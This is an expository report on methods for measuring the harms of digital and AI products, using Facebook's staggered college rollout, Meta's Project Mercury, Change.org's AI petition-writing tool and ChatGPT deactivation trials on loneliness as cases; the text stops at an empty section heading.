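Many AI systems go into use without a study of any of these kinds. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, complain that even researchers who build AI for public purposes tend to treat deployment as the end of their work, and that their field does not evaluate the results rigorously enough. A common substitute is an impact assessment, a document that predicts or describes the effects of a project or system. Its author is usually the proponent, the party that wants the project or system to go ahead, or a consultant whom the proponent pays. This is sensible in one respect, because the developer of an AI system knows the most about it and can describe it before outsiders have had a chance to study it. But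 an assessment written before release contains only the proponent's forecasts of Y(1) and Y(0), and the proponent has a stake in what those forecasts are. A prediction audit tests the forecasts by later comparing them with what happened, though researchers have mostly carried out such audits on environmental assessments.

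## Facebook: a staggered rollout studied from outside and an experiment stopped inside

Facebook's spread through American colleges between 2004 and 2006 is the closest precedent for measuring the harm of a digital product at scale. Facebook then offered profiles and lists of friends, with no feed of posts and no algorithm to rank them, so it was not an AI system. But it reached different colleges at different dates, and most students joined soon after it arrived. It also had few close substitutes, so it was fairly clear what being without Facebook meant, which isn't true of a particular chatbot today. Outside researchers later used the staggered rollout to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health. The company ran its own experiment on a similar question, then stopped it.

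### How the college study worked

Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook at Harvard in February 2004 and opened it to the general public in September 2006. In between, students could join only with an email address from a college that already had access. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compiled the dates when Facebook reached 775 colleges. They took the first 100 from earlier research and inferred the other 675 from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which then listed the newest colleges. The copies were a day and a half apart on average, so most of the dates should be right to within two days.

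The health data came from the National College Health Assessment, a survey that the American College Health Association runs twice a year. Braghieri and colleagues had all 17 waves from spring 2000 to spring 2008, with more than 430,000 responses. Colleges choose whether to take part in each wave, and only about 37 percent of the students they approach reply.

To protect the colleges' privacy, the association matched the two datasets itself and returned only the semester, not the exact date, when Facebook arrived at each student's college. The analysis divides the colleges into four groups by when they got Facebook: spring 2004, fall 2004, spring 2005, and fall 2005 or later. The main analysis leaves out students who took the survey in the semester Facebook arrived, because they may not have had access yet.

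Braghieri and colleagues measured the outcome with an index of poor mental health. They included every question about the student's recent mental health to avoid any suspicion of cherry-picking. The questions cover symptoms of depression (from feeling hopeless to attempting suicide), other conditions such as anxiety and bulimia, and whether the student had recently been diagnosed with depression, had therapy or taken medication. They put each answer on a common scale on which higher is worse, averaged the answers with equal weights, and rescaled the result so that the standard deviation across students before Facebook was 1. An effect of 0.1 therefore means that students' mental health worsened on average by a tenth of that standard deviation. To check the index, they gave about 500 present-day students the same questions and a standard depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9. The two scores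 had a correlation of 0.66.

The main estimate comes from a two-way fixed effects regression that also adjusts for age, sex, race and year of study. The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the estimate is the effect of having access to Facebook rather than of using it. This distinction matters less than usual because by September 2005 the first 100 colleges had 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates. The estimate also includes any harm to students who never joined but whose friends did.

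### How large the effect was

Facebook's arrival raised the index by 0.085 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.033. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02, a barely noticeable effect, to about 0.15, a fairly serious one. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that the 0.085 estimate is about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job.

The estimate depends somewhat on how the analysis treats students whose access was uncertain. If it includes them and counts them all as having Facebook, or all as lacking it, the effect falls to about 0.04. Some fall is expected because either choice puts many students in the wrong group.

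Press accounts differ on the size of the effect, mostly because they use different units. In the paper, the share of students whose answers indicate depression rises by 2 percentage points from a base of 25 percent, and the share with generalized anxiety disorder rises by 2 points from 16 percent. Todesco's *Caution*, a press release from Braghieri's university, reports increases of 9 percent in depression and 12 percent in anxiety. These figures express the same results relative to the starting level, but a reader could easily mistake them for percentage points.

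Facebook is also said to explain about a quarter of the rise in depression among students. This figure comes from a rough calculation in the paper. Facebook's arrival raised the share of students reporting severe depression in the past year by 2.96 percentage points, which is 24 percent of the roughly 12.15-point rise in that share between 2000 and 2019. The calculation assumes that the effect stayed the same for some 15 years, while Facebook changed almost completely, and that the effect didn't build up with use. The paper's own results cast doubt on the second assumption. When Makarin gave the figure to Hendrix (2023), in *A Causal Link Between Facebook and Mental Health*, he warned that it should be treated with a good deal of caution.

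### Trends before Facebook arrived

The estimate relies on parallel trends across the four groups of colleges. Braghieri and colleagues estimated the difference between the groups separately for each semester, going back to eight semesters before Facebook's arrival. The differences before arrival are all close to zero.

The newer estimators for staggered rollouts show an effect that grows after Facebook arrives at a college. The effect can be estimated for only two semesters after the semester of arrival, because almost no college was without Facebook by the end of 2005. The older regression shows a flat line over the same period, as expected from that method when harm builds up. Averaged over time, the effects from the four newer estimators range from 0.075 to 0.164, and all but the lowest are statistically distinguishable from zero.

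Two findings count against another explanation, that students became more willing to admit to mental illness, perhaps because they saw others discuss it on Facebook. Students skipped no fewer of the sensitive questions after Facebook arrived, and reports of other stigmatized conditions and behaviors, such as eating disorders and illegal drug use, didn't rise detectably.

### The evidence on social comparison

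Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was social comparison, meaning that students saw flattering versions of their classmates' lives and concluded that their own were worse. The effect was larger for students with more reason to feel left out or badly off, such as those who lived off campus or had credit card debt.

Facebook also led students to think their classmates drank more. An index of these beliefs rose by 0.12 standard deviations after the site arrived, while students' reports of their own drinking hardly changed (0.02). Beliefs about drug use didn't change. This fits what was on the site, since profiles at the time often showed drinking but very rarely drugs. Students already tended to overestimate their classmates' drinking before Facebook, and the extra information didn't correct this.

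This is decent evidence that Facebook gave students a distorted picture of one another, but weaker evidence that the distortion led to depression. The survey didn't follow individual students, so it can't show whether those who formed the wrong impression were the ones who became depressed. Students with credit card debt also differ from other students in many ways. The estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero. Braghieri told Hendrix that this surprised him, and suggested that younger teenagers might be the ones at risk.

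### The objection about selective colleges

In August 2023 Dean Eckles, a researcher who had previously worked for Facebook and Twitter, critiqued the study in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Eckles (2023) thinks the study is much better than most work on social media but doesn't find it very convincing. His main complaint is about which colleges got Facebook first.

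Facebook spread from Harvard to other elite universities and only later to community colleges. Among the first group of colleges to get it, 93 percent were in the top fifth for incoming students' test scores, compared with 7 percent of the last group. Students in the first group also had worse mental health before Facebook arrived. They averaged 0.06 on an index where higher scores mean worse mental health, compared with −0.03 in the last group. This gap of 0.09 is about as large as the estimated effect of Facebook.

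A constant gap would not be a problem. But if students at Harvard and Duke have a higher underlying risk of mental illness than students at a community college, there is no particular reason to expect rates in the two groups to change by the same amount from year to year. The study cannot do without this comparison, because the first and last groups provide much of the data in which one group clearly had Facebook and another clearly didn't.

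Braghieri and colleagues had published enough checks in their appendix for readers to see how much the estimate depends on it:

| Version of the analysis | Effect on the index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Each group has its own straight-line trend | 0.077 | 0.032 |
| Changes over time may differ with a college's earlier mental health | 0.104 | 0.032 |
| Changes over time may differ by region | 0.071 | 0.041 |
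| Changes over time may differ with the group's selectivity | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Without the first group | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| Without the last group | 0.084 | 0.044 |

Eckles stresses the last two rows. Without either the first or the last group, the result is no longer statistically significant. He adds that the drop from 0.085 to 0.059 is probably within the range of chance, and the authors agreed with him on this.

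They also replied that leaving out the first group should lower the estimate even if the study is right, because the effects seem to increase with students' risk and exposure, and the first group has more of both. Eckles accepts this point about the size of the average effect but doesn't think it defends the comparison, because the first group's higher risk is what makes parallel trends doubtful.

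The rest of the table is moderately reassuring. If selective colleges had been getting steadily worse relative to the others, the straight-line trends would have absorbed most of the effect, but they absorbed very little. Allowing for selectivity directly also leaves the estimate almost unchanged, though the margin of error then includes zero. This check is crude, because privacy rules let Braghieri and colleagues measure selectivity only for each of the four groups, not for each college. Diverging trends could still explain the whole result, but it would be quite a coincidence, because the gap between the first and last groups would have had to roughly double within a couple of years of Facebook's launch, after about four years with no clear sign of widening.

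The paper has a better answer to Eckles in an analysis that he mentions but doesn't assess. Students at the same college had Facebook for different lengths of time, depending on when they enrolled. In early 2006, a Harvard freshman had been exposed to it for one full semester and a senior for more than three. Braghieri and colleagues compared students within the same college and survey wave, and found that each extra semester of exposure raised the index by 0.024 (standard error 0.005). A difference in trends between Harvard and a community college can't produce this result. The comparison does depend on the assumption that the gap between seniors and freshmen would otherwise have been the same at every college. That could be wrong if, say, seniors at selective colleges were growing more anxious about finding a job.

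Eckles would also have liked a sensitivity analysis of the kind Roth and colleagues favor, showing how far trends must diverge to overturn the finding. Braghieri and colleagues have posted their data and code, which should make such an analysis easier. As things stand, Facebook's arrival more likely than not made students' mental health somewhat worse, but the figure of 0.085 doesn't deserve much confidence.

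### Paying people to leave Facebook

A randomized experiment avoids the problem that colleges that got Facebook early may have differed from those that got it later. In 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited about 1,600 Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for a month (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The people who left improved by 0.09 standard deviations on a question about feeling depressed, relative to those who stayed.

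The nearest figure in the college study is 0.07, for severe depression. Dividing it by the roughly 85 percent of students who joined gives about 0.08 per user, assuming Facebook had no effect on the rest. The agreement is striking for studies done 14 years apart with such different methods, although Braghieri worked on both. It may be partly luck, because the experiment recruited people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would give it up for a month for $102, and they were not representative of college students in 2005.

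Felton (2026) points out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that critics of social media worry about what happens when teenagers join, use the product for years, and have friends who all do the same. The typical deactivation experiment instead measures what happens when one person, usually an adult, quits for a few weeks while everyone else stays. A girl who learned at 13 to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so long after she quits. She may also miss plans that her friends make online, which would offset some of the benefit of leaving. Felton concludes that small effects in these experiments are little evidence against a large effect of social media on a whole generation. He recommends randomizing whole groups of people.

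The college rollout comes closer to answering Felton's question, since nearly everyone on a campus joined at about the same time. If effects passing from one student to another were very important, the rollout should show a much larger effect than the deactivation experiment, and it doesn't. Braghieri and colleagues note that this is consistent with most of the harm coming from a student's own use, but they warn against reading too much into the comparison because the two studies differ in many other ways.

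The other weakness of deactivation experiments is that participants' expectations can affect the results. A drug trial can give half of its patients a placebo, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. By 2018 most users had read that social media was bad for them, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The payment might also have cheered people up. Expectations can also make people feel worse, if they dread being cut off. The college study largely avoids the problem, because students answered a general health survey with no questions about social media, at a time when few people had heard that Facebook might be harmful. Trials that ask people to give up a chatbot have the same problem as the Facebook deactivation experiments.

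### Project Mercury

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, ran its own deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that the project began in 2019 and was meant to cover well-being, political polarization and news habits.

It became widely known in November 2025 through a court filing, the *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Six school districts were suing Meta and other social media companies over harm to their students, and they filed it to persuade a federal judge not to rule against them before trial. The filing quotes internal documents that Meta had to hand over, but the districts' lawyers chose the passages.

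According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then stopped further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). One employee disagreed, writing that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another compared keeping quiet about the results to the tobacco industry's conduct, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*.

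Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, an explanation that HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression* also reports. According to Meta, the pilot failed to overcome participants' existing beliefs, so people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

This objection is legitimate, and it also applies to the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the effect was imaginary. People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may believe it from experience, and if they're right, they would also gain most from quitting. The believers would therefore improve most under either explanation. Separating the two would take another study, such as one that randomly varied what participants heard about the likely effects of quitting. According to Firstpost, the filing alleges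 that Meta had planned further stages of Mercury and dropped them.

The quoted passages also give the direction of the effects but not their size, the margin of error or the number of participants, which is most of what a reader would need to judge the result. Eckles could base his critique of the college study on its published tables, but nobody outside Meta could do the same for Mercury in 2020, either to confirm the result or to support the company's reasons for distrusting it.

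The filing alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products were harmful to teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. The districts' lawyers call this a lie. It could also be literally true, because a one-week pilot on Facebook doesn't measure the harm to teenage girls from Facebook and Instagram over several years, and nothing in the quoted findings is specific to teenagers. But anyone who heard the statement would probably have assumed that Meta had no causal evidence of harm. If the filing is accurate, Meta had some, from a randomized design or something close to it, and the result pointed in the same direction as the experiment that Allcott and colleagues published in 2020. A company's public statements may therefore be true and still not reflect the causal evidence of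 harm it holds.

The courts haven't settled who was right about Mercury. In 2026 the same federal judge refused to rule for Meta without a trial in a parallel case brought by the states. Her *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* also notes that neither side had identified the statements behind the states' claims of deception, and she told the states to do so before the trial. The Oakland trial ended in a settlement on August 26, 2026 (Prothero, 2026, *Billions Will Flow to States Through Meta Settlement. Will Schools Benefit?*). Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to 52 states and territories and to change its products for young users, including daily time limits and a block on notifications during school hours (Arundel, 2026, *3 things districts need to know about the $17B Meta social media settlement*).

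## Change.org: an AI writing tool released in some countries before others

Change.org, the largest petition website, released an AI writing tool in 2023. A user types a line or two about a cause, and the tool, which runs on an OpenAI model, drafts the whole petition. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada all had it from the start of October, but Australians didn't get it until late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the eleven-week gap to estimate the tool's effects. They found that petitions became longer, more elaborate and more alike, but attracted no more support and possibly less.

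Two Change.org employees told the researchers that internal logistics had delayed the Australian release. This explanation strengthens the study's comparison between countries. If the company had held the tool back because it expected trouble in Australia, petitions there might have been changing differently even without the tool.

### How the comparison worked

Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main analysis uses the 361,635 that were in English, came from the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, and appeared before mid-December 2023. For the first 65 weeks, nobody had the tool. For the next 26, from April to September 2023, Change.org ran an A/B test in the first three countries, giving the tool to only some users. For the last eleven weeks, everyone in those three countries had the tool and nobody in Australia did.

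The analysis leaves out the 26 test weeks because outsiders couldn't tell which users had the tool. It compares the end of 2023 with a period that ended six months earlier, so the parallel trends assumption has to hold across that gap.

To check the assumption, the researchers fitted a straight line to each measure over the first 65 weeks and found no significant difference in slope between Australia and the other three countries. Roth and colleagues' warning about such tests applies here. The researchers also ran the analysis as if the tool had launched in October 2022, after an A/B test of the same length, and found no significant effects, which makes it less likely that the results reflect something that happens every autumn.

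The best evidence that the tool changed the wording of petitions comes from its later release in Australia. Before the tool was released, fewer than 1 percent of petition titles contained the word "implement". The share jumped to 4 or 5 percent in October 2023 in the three countries that had the tool, and made the same jump in Australia around December, when the tool was released there. It's hard to think of anything except the tool that would produce this pattern.

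Corpus and colleagues also preregistered the study by filing a public analysis plan, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks most interesting. The plan's primary outcome was whether a petition received a comment within 30 days. They report three departures from the plan: a stricter test of whether a petition was in English, the removal of very short petitions, and no statistical weighting in the main analysis. They re-ran the analysis with the short petitions included and, separately, with the weighting, and still found no improvement in outcomes. They later added the analysis of how similar petitions were to each other.

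### The estimated effects

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | 47 to 60 |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to 1.3 |
| Share with at least ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | −8.2 to −2.5 |

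The tool made the typical petition 49 percent longer and raised the similarity between petitions by 23 percent. To measure similarity, the researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each petition into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content and style. They then scored every pair of petitions from the same country and week, on a scale where 1 means practically identical, and averaged the scores.

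The researchers measured support using low thresholds because most petitions get almost no support. A count of signatures would mostly reflect a few petitions that went viral, and a petition about a village crossing needs fewer signatures than one about climate policy. The researchers also tried a range of other thresholds, and in every case support either fell or didn't change significantly.

The comment result is compatible with a moderate fall or a small rise. The signature result looks like clear evidence of a fall, but signatures weren't the primary outcome, and the result's margin of error depends on an awkward statistical choice.

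### Drawing conclusions from four countries

These estimates use about 279,000 petitions, but Change.org released the tool country by country, and there were only four countries. If something made petitions more popular in Australia during those eleven weeks, it affected all the Australian petitions at once, and collecting more of them wouldn't help. For example, Australia held a national referendum on October 14, 2023. If the campaign made Australians more willing to sign petitions, the increase would appear in the analysis as harm that the AI tool did in the other three countries.

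In the four countries combined, the share of petitions with ten signatures fell only from 39 to 37 percent. The estimated effect is more than twice that drop, so much of it probably comes from a rise in Australia. That rise is still evidence of harm if the share would have risen everywhere without the tool, as parallel trends implies, but not if it had a cause specific to Australia.

The intervals in the table group the data by month, which treats the 18 months as separate pieces of evidence. Corpus and colleagues also report intervals grouped by country, the level at which the company released the tool. The interval for signatures then widens to between −11.6 and 1.0 points, which includes zero. The interval for length also widens, to between 39 and 68 words, but still excludes zero. The researchers prefer the monthly version because the usual formula is unreliable with four groups. They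 are right about that, but with so few groups the formula usually makes results look too certain, so this is hardly a reason to trust the narrower interval.

A comparison of only four countries can establish little by itself. If chance had picked which country would wait for the tool, the country that waited would have the most extreme result a quarter of the time even if the tool did nothing. Studying more petitions would not lower that figure. This hardly matters for the wording of petitions, because the effect is so large and Australia, which waited, changed in the same way as soon as it got the tool. A similar estimate of whether Australian petitions lost signatures in early 2024 would be a useful second test of the harm.

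The 2.5-point estimate is more reliable than the week-by-week estimates, which show comments down by about 5 points in most weeks. It uses all 65 earlier weeks, while the week-by-week estimates compare every week with the single week just before the A/B test. Australia had only about 200 petitions a week, so its share in that one week could easily be 3 or 4 points off by chance.

New Zealand and India also got the tool late. Their trends before the release differed too much from those of the other countries for difference-in-differences, so the researchers used them in a synthetic control analysis instead. This method builds an artificial comparison country from a weighted average of Australia, New Zealand and India, with the weights chosen to match the United States, Britain or Canada as closely as possible before the release. The results were similar in direction and size. This is mildly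 reassuring, but the analysis adds only two countries, and their influence on the results depends on the weights they receive.

In another check, Corpus and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the share of writers who were new to the site and the share of petitions that named a decision-maker, and the decline in support disappeared. They treat this result with caution because the tool may have caused some of those differences, and adjusting for them would then remove part of its effect. The tool almost certainly changed the text of petitions, and it is unlikely to have increased support by much. It is much less clear whether the tool reduced support at all.

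### Writers who came back

A tool that makes petitions easier to write could attract less committed people, and average support would then fall even if the tool helped everyone who used it. The number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in Australia and the other countries before the release, so difference-in-differences couldn't test whether this happened. Compared with a forecast based on earlier numbers and seasonal patterns, there was no detectable change in the number of people writing petitions after the release.

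The researchers also looked at 4,611 people in the three countries with early access who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. The second petition was typically 39 percent longer than the first among people who gained access to the tool between the two, and 6 percent longer among people who had it for neither. This difference supports the main finding on length.

The data on comments do not clearly show that the tool made petitions do worse. Among writers who gained the tool between petitions, 30 percent of first petitions received a comment, compared with 25 percent of second ones. Corpus and colleagues stress that this fall is statistically significant, while the fall among writers who never had the tool is not. That does not establish that the first fall was bigger than the second. Their published coefficients imply an extra decline in the odds of a comment of about 9 percent,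 with a 95 percent interval from a 28 percent decline to a 16 percent increase. Second petitions also did worse among people who had the tool both times, so second petitions seem to do worse in general, and the tool may not have caused the decline.

### Access, use and other chatbots

All the main estimates are access effects, because the researchers knew which countries had the tool but not which petitions came from it.

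The researchers built a classifier to recognize the tool's writing. In the last week before the Australian release, it labeled 68 percent of petitions in the three countries as AI-written, and 28 percent in Australia. Access therefore seems to have raised the share of AI-written petitions by about 40 points. Dividing the 2.5-point fall in comments by 0.4 gives a fall of about 6 points for the petitions that AI wrote because of the tool. This calculation assumes that the tool had no effect on petitions by people who didn't use it, which is doubtful. Those petitions would also be affected if readers came to distrust anything that sounded like AI, or if polished drafts drew attention away from plainer ones. The access effect includes these consequences within a country. It is also the effect of the decision Change.org made, whether to offer the tool.

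Some of the Australian 28 percent are mistakes, since the classifier flagged about 9 percent of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Others probably came from ChatGPT or a similar product. People in all four countries could use those products, and detected AI use was similar in Australia and elsewhere before the release, so they would bias the comparison only if their use had grown at different rates for reasons unrelated to the tool. The study estimates the effect of adding a built-in tool to a petition site when people can already use ChatGPT. The effect of AI writing compared with no AI writing at all could be larger.

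Interference between countries is also possible, because everyone uses the same website. If American readers grew tired of AI-written petitions and signed Australian ones instead, the study would overstate the harm. Corpus and colleagues think few people browse the site for petitions to sign, and most arrive through links from friends, social networks or the news. If so, this bias is probably small.

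### Why better writing didn't bring more support

Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions without knowing the people or communities involved. On a five-point scale, average writing quality rose from 2.73 before the tool to 3.43 after it, and persuasiveness from 2.46 to 3.12. This was a before-after comparison, but the gains are large, and many of the later petitions came from the tool.

One would expect these gains to bring in more signatures. *Complexly worded petitions gather more signatures* (Young, 2023) describes an analysis of more than a million petitions, gathered in February 2022, in which those with more complex writing had the most signatures. Change.org's petitions showed the same pattern before the tool's release, when each extra point of persuasiveness multiplied the odds of receiving a comment by about 2.4. After the release, each extra point multiplied the odds by only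 about 1.2.

The most likely reason is that good writing used to be a sign that the petitioner would also promote the petition. A parent who spends an evening writing a petition about a dangerous crossing will probably also send it to every other parent at the school. The petition is well written, but it gets signatures mostly because the parent shared it. With the tool, someone can spend two minutes on a petition, publish text that is just as polished, and then forget about it. This weakens the link between polish and support without raising average support.

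Corpus and colleagues similarly suggest that people feel less ownership of a petition that AI wrote and so promote it less. They offer two other explanations. The drafts may sound better without containing any more information, and titles did become slightly less concrete. Readers may also suspect AI and be put off, although Change.org didn't tell them at the time that a petition might be AI-written. Another possibility is that people have limited time for petitions, in which case better writing by everyone can't raise the average. The study has no data on who shared what or on what readers thought, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

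### Which of these changes is a harm

Longer and more similar petitions aren't harmful in themselves, and it isn't obvious who they make worse off. People who used the tool saved time and got a text that strangers rate more highly. Petition topics barely changed, so the similarity probably reflects how people wrote about their causes more than which causes they chose.

The people most likely to be worse off are committed writers and the officials who read petitions. If a careful, detailed petition used to show that its author was serious, and now anyone can produce one, committed writers lose a way to stand out, even if they never use the tool, and officials lose a way to tell which petitions deserve attention. The weaker link between persuasiveness and comments is consistent with this, but the study didn't measure how officials respond, so this harm remains a plausible guess.

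A fall in signatures would be a more direct harm to petition writers. According to *How Change.org Works for Petition Starters and Campaigns* (2026), a guide on the company's site, Change.org notifies the decision-maker once a petition has ten signatures. If the same rule applied in 2023 and the estimate is right, about one petition in twenty failed to reach ten signatures because of the tool. But others can benefit when a petition falls short, such as a school targeted by an unfair one.

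Signatures are a particularly poor measure when the petition is false. The Transparency Project's *Can you trust the information in popular petitions?* (2024) describes a woman who used the tool to draft a petition about Cafcass, the agency that advises English family courts on children's welfare. The draft cited a survey in which 70 percent of parents had disagreed with a Cafcass officer's account of their interview. It attributed the survey to The Transparency Project, a group that writes about the family courts and had never run a survey on Cafcass. When the group tried the tool itself, the third attempt produced a very similar survey attributed to a legal publisher, but the group could find no trace of that one either.

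Five attempts by one group can't show how common this is, and people also make up statistics without help. But researchers could estimate the tool's effect with the design that Corpus and colleagues used, by checking the factual claims in a random sample of petitions from each country before and after the release and comparing the changes. In the existing analysis, an invented statistic that wins over readers would count as a success for the tool.

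### What eleven weeks and public data can't show

Many of the possible harms would take longer than eleven weeks to develop. Readers may need to see many similar petitions before they stop trusting them, and officials may take years to start ignoring them. Writers might also get better at using the tool, which would make the early results too pessimistic. The comparison ended once Australia had the tool. The product has also changed. The company briefly switched to a different language model in mid-2024, which made petitions noticeably shorter, and by early 2026 some visitors to the home page could start a petition only with AI.

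The A/B test could have answered some of these questions much better. If Change.org assigned users to it at random, as companies usually do, it was a randomized trial with nearly 80,000 petitions. If half of the users had received the tool, the margin of error on the share of petitions with a comment would have been about 0.7 points, compared with almost 4 in the published estimate. With only a tenth of users receiving it, the margin would still have been about 1.1 points. The test ran for six months, so it could also have shown whether the effect on a writer changed with experience. Change.org was testing different prompts during those months, and a record of who saw which version might have shown whether some drafts worked better than others.

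A trial of individual users would have missed some effects, because petitions from both groups would have appeared on the same site and might have competed for the same readers. The country comparison is better suited to measuring effects on the whole site. But the company could also have used its records to count the people who started a petition and gave up. If the tool helped more of them finish, that would be a real benefit that researchers cannot measure from published petitions alone.

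## Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks: randomized evidence on loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The trial asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Because everyone in it used ChatGPT, it could test whether some ways of using ChatGPT make people lonelier than others, but not whether using it makes people lonelier than not using it. Between May and July 2026, a team led from Stanford University came closer to answering that second question by paying ChatGPT users to stop.

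### What the MIT and OpenAI trial could compare

Researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. Each group paired one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the participant liked). At the end, people assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, and people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text. The differences were 0.04 points or less on a scale from 1 to 4.

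Even these comparisons are weaker than they look, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time each person spent with ChatGPT, and the version people used affected that time. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. Someone who types for six minutes may be a keener user than someone who talks for six minutes, so comparing them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

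Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the groups over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so this part of the study only compares participants before and after. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

More worryingly, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for their scores at the start. But only the version of ChatGPT and the topics were assigned at random. Participants chose how long to talk, from about 1 minute a day for the lightest user to 28 for the heaviest. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't correct for that. The researcher Dunigan Folk, who found that loneliness and chatbot use each predict the other,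 similarly told the news site 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could be driving both. Such correlations also vary in direction. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), heavier chatbot use overall goes with higher well-being, while use for companionship goes with lower well-being.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the random groups from the same trial to test whether the topic of conversation changes whom people want to talk to about personal issues. The share who would choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who chose their own, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to non-personal topics. In the personal-topics group, the share who would choose a human fell by 10.3 points. Talking to ChatGPT about oneself, even on instruction, therefore seems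 to make people more willing to do it again.

Before the trial began, 31.6 percent of the personal-topics group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group, a wider gap than chance should produce between groups of about 330. The analysis partly addresses this by adjusting for people's starting answers. The answers are also only stated preferences, and choosing AI isn't in itself a harm.

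### How the deactivation trial worked

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day.

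The comparison group gave up AI for only one day. Having them abstain at all was meant to make the two groups' experience of the study more alike, so that dropout rates would be similar and fewer people would guess what the researchers hoped to find. Participants earned $40 per week of abstinence, or $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. An OpenAI grant helped pay them, but the company had no role in the design or analysis.

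A Chrome extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants, including ChatGPT's rivals, so the trial estimates the effect of AI assistants in general rather than of one product. The extension also checked each participant's ChatGPT history, which includes conversations on other devices, but it could have missed someone using another company's app on a phone. Among those who finished the study, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of the one-day group fully complied, as far as the researchers could tell.

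Participants filled in five surveys, one before the two weeks and four during them, along with short daily reports on whom they had seen and what they had done. They completed a follow-up two weeks after the end, when everyone could use AI again.

Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84 percent of participants, and only about 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so most participants were not using ChatGPT as a friend.

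### What changed and what didn't

The figures below compare the change in the two-week group with the change in the one-day group, in units of each measure's standard deviation before the trial.

| Outcome | Effect of giving up AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
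| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness at the two-week follow-up | −0.16 | 0.016 |

An effect of 0.10 is small, enough to move a person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. The p-value implies a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero. Emotional state and broader psychological well-being didn't change detectably, either during the two weeks or at the follow-up.

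Zhao and colleagues think AI assistants displace small exchanges between people. Someone who would once have asked a parent for a recipe, or a colleague for ideas, asks ChatGPT instead, and the conversation doesn't happen. The daily reports fit this explanation, since the gap in social contact between the groups widened over the two weeks. It fits less well with what participants wrote about their experience. About 42 percent of the two-week group's written answers described better social interactions, and another 42 percent described little or no change. Fewer than 8 percent mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI.

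Giving up ChatGPT reduced loneliness no more among people who had used AI heavily before the trial than among lighter users. If AI displaces conversations, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The effect was larger among people who had started using ChatGPT earlier, perhaps because it had become a bigger part of their routines. But early users also differ from later ones in other ways, and making two such comparisons increases the chance that one will show a pattern by coincidence.

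### How well the result holds up

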